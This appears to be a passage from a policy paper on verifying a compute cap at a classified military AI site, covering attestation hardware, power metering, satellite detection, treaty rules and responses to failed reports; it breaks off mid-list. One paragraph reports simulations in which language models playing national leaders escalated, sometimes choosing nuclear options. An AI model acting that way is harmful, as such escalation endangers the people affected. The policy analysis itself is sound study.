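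An open design addresses the fear that a manufacturer put a backdoor in the plans, but it does not show that the factory followed them. Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem for TEE-based verification and describes chip fabrication and supply chains as still quite opaque. An auditor with access to the factory would help, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

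An open root of trust is only a small part of an AI chip. At an excluded site, the host state would still have to decide whether to trust the rest of the accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors and a secret design. If the state already used that accelerator for its own reasons, it would mainly need to consider how much risk the attestation hardware added. An open root of trust might even reduce the risk by replacing a secret component with one whose design the state could inspect.

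A guarantee processor could add considerably more risk. Some versions read the accelerator's memory to work out what it has been doing, and at a military site that memory contains the secrets. The military would want the processor to have access to as little data as possible. A processor that received only a count of instructions would have much less to leak, but would give the verifier fewer ways to check the count.

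The verifier also wants a sealed enclosure that erases its keys if the host state opens it, while the host state wants to open it from time to time to check that nobody has hidden anything inside. Both sides could take apart random units from each delivery before installation, but after that the host state could not examine the hardware in its own servers without appearing to cheat.

### Two devices that check each other

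Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop pursuing general-purpose processors and AI chips that both sides trust. Each side would instead supply simple devices that it trusts, and the two sets of devices would check each other's results. Only a few passive optical parts would need joint inspection, because they control which device receives which data.

No published version covers a site that reports only a total, but adapting the idea to Enclave 07's summing device is fairly simple:

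1. The chips send their signed readings along an optical fibre to a splitter, which copies the light onto two outgoing fibres. A splitter has no power supply and no logic, so there is little in it to rig.
2. One copy goes to a small computer that the host state supplied, and the other to one that the verifier supplied.
3. Each computer checks the signatures, adds the readings and fills in the same fixed form.
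4. The verifier's computer signs its form. The host state compares it with its own result before letting it out through a one-way link.

If the verifier's computer added a secret message to the form, the host state would notice the difference and stop the release. If the host state altered the form afterwards, the signature check would fail. The two computers should use different parts and software so that a single flaw does not affect both. Either side could remove a splitter at short notice and take it to a laboratory, as long as spares were ready.

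The arrangement still puts a rival's computer on a military base. The host state would have physical custody of the computer's signing key, which would give it opportunities to tamper. The computer would be better placed in a sealed room at the perimeter, where the verifier's staff could visit without entering the enclave. It would receive the chip readings through a one-way link and connect to nothing else. Using the signed commitments described earlier could remove the need for this computer, but would mean releasing a few megabytes instead of a short form.

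In both versions, redundancy removes the need to trust the other side's summing device, but someone still has to trust the meters that count the operations.

Cankaya proposes a different way to check the work itself, using taps on the data centre's network. The taps record hashes of the traffic, and the verifier later picks random samples for the two sides to run again in a guarded room, perhaps with only three racks of servers. A simple, trusted device sends a powerful but untrusted machine the inputs for a calculation without the result the data centre claimed, so the machine cannot fake a match. The trusted device then compares the two results.

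This design could work well in a civilian data centre. In an excluded enclave, the samples would contain classified work, and the verifier's own equipment would process them. Cankaya acknowledges that leaking even a few bits from that room could matter. The design also relies on cameras, sensors or guards. A military that accepted these conditions would have little reason to ask for exclusion.

The main practical advantage of Cankaya's design is speed. Cankaya wants a system that can go into existing data centres within weeks or months, whereas auditable accelerators would take years to develop and deploy. The system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, Enclave 07's chips would cost $240 million, so the 1% target would be $2.4 million. However, the design does not track chips, so another system would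 have to find any data centre that the host state had not declared.

### Moving the computing somewhere else

Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. If a large computing cluster is in the same building as a command centre, an inspector checking the chips may also learn about the command centre. A cluster in a separate building might not need an exemption from inspection, in which case the military would not have to decide whether to trust the attestation hardware.

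Moving computers to a separate site helps keep inspectors away from sensitive surroundings, but it does much less to protect secret work, such as training a model on intercepted messages. A distant site also needs a secure connection to its users, which an enemy could cut. Still, a military could run large training jobs at a separate site under inspection and keep only the systems that officers use every day inside the enclave.

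Limiting the number of chips in an enclave could remove the need for a meter. An enclave with no more than 1,300 H100-class chips could not exceed the invented cap in 16-bit arithmetic. If the cap counted 8-bit operations in full, the limit would be about 650 chips. The verifier would still need a way to make sure that there were no other chips.

The comparison below assumes an air-gapped, classified site.

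| Approach | What the host state must accept | Its main remaining fear | What the verifier still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly audited chips | Monitoring hardware beside each accelerator | A flaw added in the factory | Proof that the chips match the open design |
| Two devices that check each other | A small rival-built computer, preferably at the perimeter | Leaks through physical emissions | A reason to trust the chips' meters |
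| Moving most of the work | Inspectors at the new site | Exposure of the work that moves | Assurance that no large jobs remain in the enclave |

These approaches can be combined. Each government could make its own summing device, using an open design for the root of trust and different parts for the rest. The military could also move its largest jobs elsewhere, so that less depended on the meters. The combination seems more promising than any one approach, but the host state would have to reveal more about how it uses AI than under a simple exemption.

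### Why a meter is easier to accept than a lock

Whether a military accepts the hardware may depend more on whether it only reports compute or also enforces limits than on any detail of the chip's design. A reporting device records how much computing the chips have done. An enforcement device can also slow or stop the chips when they reach a limit, as Petrie's security blocks would when their licences ran out.

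If a reporting device fails, the host state may face a false accusation, while a failed enforcement device may cost the military its computers in the middle of a war. Enforcement also gives the licence issuer some power over the site, and a rival that issued the licences could delay a renewal during a crisis. NVIDIA compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. A host state would be even less likely to accept such a control if a rival army held it.

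A separate reporting device is also easier to secure than an enforcement device because it only has to receive data. The host state can connect it to the accelerator through a one-way link, and can confirm that no commands can travel back by inspecting a simple optical part. An enforcement device needs some way to affect the chip, and anyone who finds a flaw in the device may be able to use the same route. A meter built into the accelerator lacks the protection of a one-way link because it shares the accelerator's silicon.

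Some reporting designs effectively include an off-switch. An enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when it detects an intrusion could also do so after a nearby explosion or a power surge. A military would have good reason to insist on a version that erases only the attestation key. The chip would then keep working but could no longer sign reports, and the verifier would investigate why the reports had stopped. This version gives up the "fail bricked" protection that Davidad wants, in which a device that someone has broken into can no longer compute.

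Hardware that only reports compute would reassure the military, but the verifier would learn of violations late. If Enclave 07 ran every chip at full speed from 1 January, it would pass the cap on 15 January. An enforcement device could stop the chips at that point. With quarterly reports that leave the site on 10 April, the verifier would learn of the violation 85 days after it occurred.

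## Checking the reported total from outside the site

A chip that never signs a reply adds nothing to Enclave 07's report, however hard it works.

Some chips, such as the A100, the H100's predecessor, are too old to sign attestations. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so about 4,100 of them running at full speed could use up the hypothetical cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter. The host state could also use unregistered chips, or remove the meter from a registered one and claim that the chip had broken.

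To look for such chips, the verifier needs evidence that does not come from the chips themselves. Electricity use is the most useful evidence of extra work at a known site, while satellite images, sales records and informants are more useful for finding a second site.

### How much computing fits inside a power error

Chips need electricity to compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the demand at about 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 kW per chip. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one H100. The H100 itself uses 700 W, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and the equipment around it uses the rest. At 1 kW per chip, the 8,000 chips in Enclave 07 would draw about 8 MW when busy.

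If the verifier can estimate the site's power use only to within 10% or 20%, the host state could run extra chips whose power use falls within that margin.

| Error in the estimate | Power it could hide | Extra H100-class chips | Extra FLOP in a quarter at full speed | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 MW | 800 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 62% |
| 20% | 1.6 MW | 1,600 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 123% |

At 40% of peak speed, the hidden work would equal 25% or 49% of the cap. These shares are large because the cap is only 16% of what the site could do at full speed. To notice hidden chips that could use a tenth of the cap, the verifier would need to know the site's power use to within about 1.6%. A rough estimate would be enough if the cap were looser.

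A low power reading is more useful to the verifier than a high one. If Enclave 07 averaged 1 MW over the quarter, it could have run only about 1,000 H100s at full speed, which comes to 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The site would be under its cap whatever its chips had reported.

That conclusion depends on the type of chip, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. The power per H100-equivalent would fall from 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW, at which 8 MW could support about 18,000 H100-equivalents. Attestation would show the class of the registered chips, but hidden chips might be newer.

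### From electricity to operations

Baker and colleagues describe a more careful method called compute accounting. The verifier uses analog sensors, such as electricity meters, to estimate how much computing a site did, then checks whether the declared work accounts for that amount. An ordinary data centre would declare its jobs, which the verifier would check separately, but Enclave 07 declares none, so the verifier would have to use its signed total instead.

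The simplest version counts chip-hours. A meter on the power unit that feeds each server can show when the server's chips are busy. The verifier then assumes that the site used its chips about as efficiently as anyone could:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed efficiency).

Baker and colleagues note that AI training already commonly reaches about 50% of peak speed. At that efficiency, Enclave 07's total of 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 4.7 million chip-hours. In the earlier example, however, its chips ran for 5.8 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed. If inspectors assumed 50%, an honest site would have to account for 1.1 million chip-hours of work that it never did.

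If the verifier assumed 40%, the false alarm would disappear, but a host state that secretly reached 50% could then hide 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the cap. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help an honest operator become more efficient, but a military would probably decline that help.

Another version estimates the operations directly from power:

N = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt,

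where N is the number of operations, P is the chips' power draw at time t, and e is the number of operations they perform per joule of energy. A chip that draws 700 W and performs a trillion operations per joule does 700 trillion operations a second. The integral adds up these amounts over the quarter.

This version suits an aggregate report better because the verifier can compare N directly with the metered total. At an ordinary data centre, the verifier would also have to correct for calculations that the chips repeat to save memory, but Enclave 07's meters already count these repeats.

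The energy per operation, e, is hard to determine because it changes with the work. A chip uses more energy per operation when it handles longer numbers or fetches more data from memory. Energy use also rises faster than computing speed as the chip's clock rate increases. Temperature has a small effect, and Meta saw speed vary by 1–2% with the time of day while it trained its Llama 3 models. A meter on the whole building also measures the energy used by cooling and ordinary processors, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract.

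The same power record may therefore fit different numbers of operations, depending on whether the site was training a model or running a finished one. Baker and colleagues would let the operator show which it was by producing the results of the work, but an excluded enclave would have to keep those results secret.

### What a perfect power meter would miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much freedom this gives a cheat. They ran matrix multiplications on an A100 and varied the number format, the values in the matrices and where the chip stored them. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of the number format. Within 16-bit arithmetic it ranged only from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, and most of that variation arose because some values make more of the chip's transistors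 switch than others.

Their idle chip also drew anything from 60 to 101 W, after an allowance for measurement error, depending on what it had just been doing. The verifier has to accept any reading that an honest site could produce, and a cheat can use the difference:

hidden operations ≤ [(e₁ − e₀) × D + S] / e₂.

Here D is the declared number of operations, e₁ and e₀ are the highest and lowest energy they could have needed per operation, S is the uncertainty in idle energy, and e₂ is the energy a hidden operation uses. The host state does the declared work with as little energy as possible and uses the energy it saves for secret work.

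For Enclave 07, D is 8.3 × 10²⁴. With the A100's 16-bit figures, the first term in the brackets is 9.0 × 10¹² joules. An idle uncertainty of 41 W on each of 8,000 chips adds 2.6 × 10¹² joules over the quarter. The lowest energy measured for a hidden 16-bit operation in the experiments was 0.76 picojoules, so the spare energy would be enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ hidden FLOP, one and a half times the cap. H100s would give a somewhat different figure. The lowest measurements came from multiplying zeros, which trains nothing, so a real cheat would hide less.

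Kimpson and colleagues express their results as a share of the computing that the machine could do in its declared number format. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. This worst case assumes that everything favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible, but a schedule they constructed still hid at least 41%.

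The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier had more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions. An excluded site could not allow that. Even 5.9% of Enclave 07's capacity would be 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a third of its cap.

These calculations assume a perfect meter that measures only the chips' power use. A meter at the fence would give a less accurate estimate, because it would also measure the power used by the cooling, the lights and everything else on the base.

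### Which meters can stay outside

Only the crudest form of compute accounting works without entry. The table is an inference from what each measurement requires.

| Position of the meter | What the verifier can estimate | Entry needed | What the reading could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply line at the fence | Energy used by the whole base | No | How busy the base is |
| Separate line to the computing building | Energy used by the chips and their cooling | No, if the line can be metered at the fence | How busy the computers are |
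| Power unit of each server | Active chip-hours | Yes | When each server works |
| Supply cable of each chip | Energy used by each chip, and the type of work | Yes | Whether the site is training a model |

Inspectors could fit the inner meters before the site opened, but somebody would have to return to check them. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the logs on the premises while the owner watches, as the IAEA does, and look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. A meter at the fence would also require inspectors to enter if the base could generate its own power, because most of the places to look for a generator are inside.

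Sensors close to the chips can be very good at detecting what kind of work the chips are doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to the power supply of one H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, even when the operator tried to disguise it. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

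The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too little to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, 8,000 chips would produce about two million false alarms in a quarter. The method also depends on honest reference recordings. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the recordings used to set the alarm level made the detector miss one form of hidden training completely and did not increase false alarms on permitted work.

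The larger problem for Enclave 07 is that the detector detects model training, which the agreement allows as long as the site stays under its cap. Whether the site trains models is also one of the secrets that the aggregate report protects.

Power readings taken at the fence might also reveal some of that information. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the electricity use of an entire data centre and develops a detector that follows the repeating pattern of training. The host state would have good reason to insist that the meter release only the total energy used over the quarter. The verifier would lose little, since its estimate of total compute depends mainly on that figure.

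### What satellites can find

The verifier already knows roughly where a declared site such as Enclave 07 is. Satellite images can show whether the site is growing, and its cooling equipment is the best clue to its power use. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counts the cooling units outside a building and the fans on each one. The count indicates how much heat the site can remove, and therefore the most power it can use, but not how much it computed.

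Finding an undeclared site is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. Even a complete copy of Enclave 07 would draw only 8 MW. A secret hall with 1,300 H100s, enough to use up a whole cap, would draw 1.3 MW.

Smaller sites escape notice because their cooling looks ordinary:

- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres.
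- At 1,000, it can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket.
- At 100, it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The 10 MW line comes from one open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. The study's image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. These four misses are little evidence of where detection begins to fail between 3.2 and 10 MW, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The line also depends on nobody hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

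Scher and Thiergart suggest using infrared images, because a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. They doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others. Underground halls might require seismic sensors. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these sensors have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are little use for a search.

Electricity records could narrow the search, but many facilities draw a steady 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners can produce similar loads. A host state may also control the utilities that supply the records.

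### Chips that nobody can place

Sales records can put an upper bound on the number of chips a state could be hiding. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, facilities located through public sources held only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. That search was for large facilities, so a determined effort could find more. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026.

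Finding out who owns the chips is much easier. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to a company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and the rest belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

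The limit is very loose for this purpose. A million H100-class chips could perform about 770 times Enclave 07's compute cap in one quarter.

Records should work better for new chips, because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at those factories could make sure that every new chip entered the registry. Untraced chips would then matter less each year as they aged. But a host state with its own chip factories would supply both the production records and the aggregate report, so inspectors would have to check its factories too.

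### People who know

A secret computing hall needs builders, technicians and engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Altering the meters would require rarer skills, and one researcher they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security specialists.

One proposal is for employees to regularly visit a building that the verifier controls, so that an informant would not stand out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests financial rewards for informants, and asylum for them and their families.

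These ideas would be hard to apply at a military site. Its staff have passed security checks, may be under surveillance, and could go to prison for revealing their work. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a small, loyal team could also keep a secret more easily. An informant might reveal that a hall exists, but few informants would know how many operations its chips had performed.

National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the host state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. Their evidence is harder for other countries to check, particularly when sharing it would expose a source. Scher notes that arms treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means, such as satellites, and prohibited interference with that monitoring. An AI agreement could include the same rule and forbid the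 host state to cover its cooling equipment or disguise its power lines.

### When weak checks fail together

Several unreliable checks can add up to a fairly good one. Suppose that power records have a 30% chance of exposing a secret hall, satellite images 20% and informants 25%. If the checks are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42,

so the verifier has a 58% chance of finding it. False alarms add up in the same way. If each check wrongly raised suspicion in 5% of quarters, an honest state would face at least one false alarm in about 46% of years.

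The calculation fails when the checks share a weakness. Suppose the radars, workshops and ordinary servers on Enclave 07's base share a power line with the AI chips, and the host state can plausibly say their demand varies by 1 MW. That variation could hide the power used by 1,000 extra H100s, which could perform 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a quarter, or 77% of the cap. The same explanation would account for additional cooling units in satellite images and extra heat in infrared ones, so the host state could use it to dismiss all three pieces of evidence.

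Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. This assumption is reasonable when the host state is hiding the building, but much less reasonable at a known base, where the state only has to give an innocent reason for the power and the heat.

Repeating a check may not help if it fails for the same reason each time. If a hall runs on its own generator, its power use will be missing from the utility's records every quarter. An informant could still expose the generator, and so could a satellite image of its exhaust or fuel deliveries. A verifier with a limited budget would therefore gain more from adding a check that fails for different reasons than from improving one it already has.

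An agreement could also require a separate power line for the computing building, with a sealed meter where the line crosses the fence. The host state could then no longer use the most convenient excuse for an unusual reading, that radars or workshops drew the power. It would have to connect any backup generators through the same meter, and its officers might object that a dedicated line shows an attacker which cable to cut.

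## Which treaty rules a total can support, and what follows a failed report

Suppose Enclave 07's meters are sound and the verifier believes its total of 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the quarter. That total shows the site stayed under its cap of 10²⁵, but it is much less useful for checking most of the other rules that negotiators might want.

The table sets five possible rules against the aggregate report. The judgments are inferences from what the report contains.

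| Rule | What the report shows about a declared enclave | What the verifier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips | A minimum number of chips | A national registry and a search for unregistered chips |
| Cap on operations per quarter | Whether the registered chips complied | Confidence in the meters and a search for hidden chips |
| Ban on training runs above a certain size | The largest run that could have taken place | Evidence that no run continued into another quarter or at another site |
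| Limit on training as a share of all computing | Nothing about the share | A way to tell training from other work |
| Ban on certain uses | Nothing | Access to the models or their outputs |

### What the total says about training

No training run can use more computation than the site performed, so a total puts an upper limit on the size of any run. A common estimate for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

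Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with two in the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and about four in the backward pass. Training a model with 10¹¹ (100 billion) parameters on 10¹³ (10 trillion) tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Enclave 07 could finish that run in about 22 days at 40% of peak speed, with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its allowance left.

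This would be a substantial model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, puts the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The invented cap would allow two such runs every quarter.

The total is more helpful if the agreement bans only much larger runs. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, Enclave 07 would need its full allowance for ten quarters to reach it. At full speed, it could start 15 days before the end of the first quarter and finish 15 days into the tenth, so its reports would rule out any banned run shorter than about two years. But the host state could divide the work among several sites. One enclave could use up its allowance in 15 days at full speed, and a courier could then take the partly trained model to the next. Ten enclaves of the same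 size could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under five months without any site exceeding its own cap. A joint cap on all excluded enclaves would close most of this gap.

The total is nearly useless for checking smaller limits. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which Enclave 07 could complete in 35 hours at full speed. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, which would take three and a half hours. A quarterly total of 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could include a training run eight times the first limit or no training at all.

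A rule on the balance between training and inference (running a finished model) has the same problem. Inference needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter for each token. The 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that would train the model in the example could instead run it on 30 trillion tokens. A site that obeys the cap on all operations also obeys any absolute limit on training set at or above that cap. But if the agreement allowed, say, up to 20% of the site's computing to go to training, no total could show whether the site had complied.

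One option in the MIRI draft is to restrict the connections between chips, because with 2025 algorithms, training needs far more bandwidth than inference. Inspectors could check the network equipment before it entered an excluded enclave, but not whether technicians added faster cables later.

A compute total cannot support a ban on certain uses. If the example model read and wrote 1,000 tokens to recommend a target, it would perform about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or one fifty-billionth of the cap. The total would be practically the same whether or not the military had used the model this way.

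### Whether compute tracks military risk

Cankaya expects high-level totals to be insufficient against covert AI development because they reveal little about what a system does or what its developers trained it on. Even if the totals were exact, a state could keep every site under its cap and still break a rule on autonomous weapons.

Fujimoto and Benz are more hopeful about compute. They hypothesize that compute is more closely tied to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally, and propose a tamper-resistant system for monitoring military compute use across the participating countries. Limiting the system to armed forces would avoid some objections to regulating compute in general, such as that it harms innovation and commercial privacy.

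They present this as a hypothesis and give no data for it. The research they propose would measure how compute affects the capabilities behind autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. The effect might well differ among the three. Strategic planning may improve with bigger models, while a model that recognizes vehicles from a drone has to run on a small chip and may need comparatively little training.

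Some of the evidence in their own paper suggests that compute is not the main concern. They describe 2024 simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat, played national leaders. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear options. In a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, better reasoning did not remove the risk of catastrophic behaviour. Both studies used simulations, and neither directly tested the effect of training compute. Still, if models of different abilities share the problem, whether a model is placed in a command post may matter more than how much compute was used to train it.

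Cankaya disagrees with Fujimoto and Benz less than it appears. Cankaya wants to verify detailed rules against a state that is cheating, which a total cannot do, while Fujimoto and Benz want a measurable quantity that negotiators can limit, such as total compute. If their hypothesis is correct, a cap on military compute would reduce some risks without anyone learning what the models do, though it would still miss a hidden site. Baker and colleagues similarly note that even robust proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations leaves open whether that limit serves the policy's purpose.

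For now, the case for reporting only total compute is strongest when the parties mainly fear a rapid build-up of very large models, and weak when they fear particular weapons. Presenting a FLOP cap in a treaty as a control on those weapons would be misleading.

### A cap that loosens by itself

A fixed cap also permits more capable models every year. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to train an AI system to a given ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a fixed cap would allow nine times as much effective compute after two years. The next table shows how far the cap would have to fall to stay equally strict.

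| Years after signing | Worth of a fixed 10²⁵ cap, in first-year terms | Cap needed to stay equally strict | Time for 8,000 H100s to use it up at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 15 days |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 days |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 39 hours |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 13 hours |

If the cap fell smoothly at this rate, it would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the second quarter, and Enclave 07 would be in breach if it again performed 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

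A lower cap is also harder to verify. At the start, a host state would have to disable the meters on about 1,300 chips to double its allowance, and random tests on 17 chips would probably detect this. After two years, when the cap has fallen to a ninth of its original level, the state would need to disable only about 145, and inspectors would have to test around 160 chips for the same assurance. The uncertainties in the power readings would stay the same size as the cap fell.

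Progress may not be smooth either. The MIRI draft cites a finding that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A military that made such a discovery inside an excluded enclave would have strong reason to keep it secret. The parties would then adjust the cap to match published algorithms while one of them used better ones. To prevent this, the MIRI draft bans research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient to train, but a compute total provides no evidence of whether such research is taking place.

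### Who would lower the cap

Negotiators could write a schedule for lowering the cap into the agreement, such as a two-thirds cut every year. That would avoid repeated bargaining, but the schedule would be wrong whenever progress sped up or slowed down. They could instead meet to set a new cap, or let a technical body change it.

The MIRI draft combines the last two. The head of its technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years. Over three years, a threefold annual gain would multiply the effective size of a fixed cap by 27.

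The veto would matter because every cut hurts someone. After two years of cuts, the military could use less than 2% of what Enclave 07's $240 million worth of chips can do. The side with more chips would have more idle hardware, and the side with worse algorithms would complain that a cut based on its rival's progress left it behind. Because the meter counts routine use and training together, officers who use a finished model to translate documents would lose computing time along with the people training new models.

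Arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels before, but none has lowered them again every few months. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the major naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. New design ideas alone did not loosen either limit, at least not nearly this fast.

A modest version might be more durable. The parties could agree on annual cuts too small to offset expected efficiency gains and accept that the agreement would only slow a race. They would have to say so openly, because a cap that halves each year still allows effective compute to grow by 50% a year if efficiency triples annually.

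### How the MIRI draft treats military chips

The MIRI draft is much stricter than a total-only arrangement. It covers any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Enclave 07 has 500 times as many chips as that threshold. The draft monitors training runs starting at 10²² FLOP and bans them starting at 10²⁴. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring level in about a week and the ban in about two years.

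Each country would have 120 days to gather these clusters into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days, the same interval as the aggregate report. The register would include nearly all the details that the report leaves out. Moving chips would require approval and, except in an emergency, at least 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

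The draft also settles, at least in principle, how to count operations in different number formats. It counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one, and a 32-bit operation counts as two.

Military sites would get lighter inspection but would not be exempt. Article VII provides for continuous on-site verification of declared clusters and lets the technical body vary the methods according to a site's sensitivity. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The commentary says that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but that the parties would still have to verify that these sites were not doing dangerous AI work. It adds that special treatment could look unfair to everyone else.

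Another paragraph of Article VII would be a serious obstacle for a total-only site. If the technical body decides that current methods cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors or some other approved method must confirm that they stay off. According to the draft's commentary, remote attestation is at an early stage, and chip owners could probably get around remote methods if nobody knew where the chips were, for example by declining to install new firmware. Current chips probably also have security flaws that would let their owners bypass monitoring.

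These provisions suggest that Enclave 07 would have to shut down or admit inspectors if the draft took effect today. The commentary estimates that it would take another two to five years to develop chip security that could resist a state trying to cheat covertly, then perhaps one or two years to retrofit chips that were already being tracked. A total might then be enough to verify a generous cap on operations, but it would still not show that a site had obeyed the 10²⁴ limit on training runs.

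The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected sites as a backup, and a country must open the site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 a year, but each inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own base. An agreement with excluded enclaves would need a different rule, because otherwise this last resort would be unavailable for the sites the verifier knows least about.

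### Silence and contradiction

A report can fail in two ways. It may not arrive, or it may arrive with a valid signature and conflict with other evidence.

A verifier can easily notice a missing report but may struggle to tell why it is missing. The summing device may have broken, a courier may have been delayed, or the host state may be hiding a violation. Baker and colleagues identify two ways to treat a party that refuses to cooperate. An agreement can treat the refusal as a presumed breach of the underlying rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural violation in its own right. In the second case, the verifier can act on the missing report without claiming that the site exceeded its cap.

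The remedy for a broken meter depends on how many chips it affects. If the agreement counts unreadable chips at peak speed, as suggested earlier, and has already done so for the 100 silent ones, Enclave 07 could lose about another 140 readings before the rule alone pushed it over the cap. If a firmware fault wiped out all 8,000 readings, the rule would assign the site 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times the cap, for what might be an innocent mistake. A failure that large needs an investigation instead of automatic counting at peak speed.

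A report that other evidence contradicts is potentially more serious, because a false total with a valid signature may mean that somebody has tampered with the hardware. But the other evidence could also be wrong. If readings from a power meter at the fence suggested twice the reported computing, the verifier might first ask the host state to open the cryptographic commitments for a random set of chips, then recall some of those chips for testing. A strange defect in one chip could be a manufacturing fault, but the same unexplained change to the meters in five chips would be very hard to excuse.

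### Immediate breach or graded steps

The strictest response is to treat any missing report as a breach. It is simple, and it gives a host state no time to exploit an excuse. Its weakness is false alarms. Suppose that a country has 20 excluded enclaves and that each has a 2% chance of innocently missing a report in any quarter. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

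1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 80%.

An honest country would be in breach in four years out of five. Its rival would either learn to ignore breaches, which would protect a real cheat, or respond to each one and wreck the agreement.

The alternative is a series of steps with short deadlines. The dispute procedure in the MIRI draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, against ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An excluded enclave might follow a longer sequence, invented here for illustration:

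1. Within 5 days, the host state explains the failure and tries to produce the report again from the stored counts.
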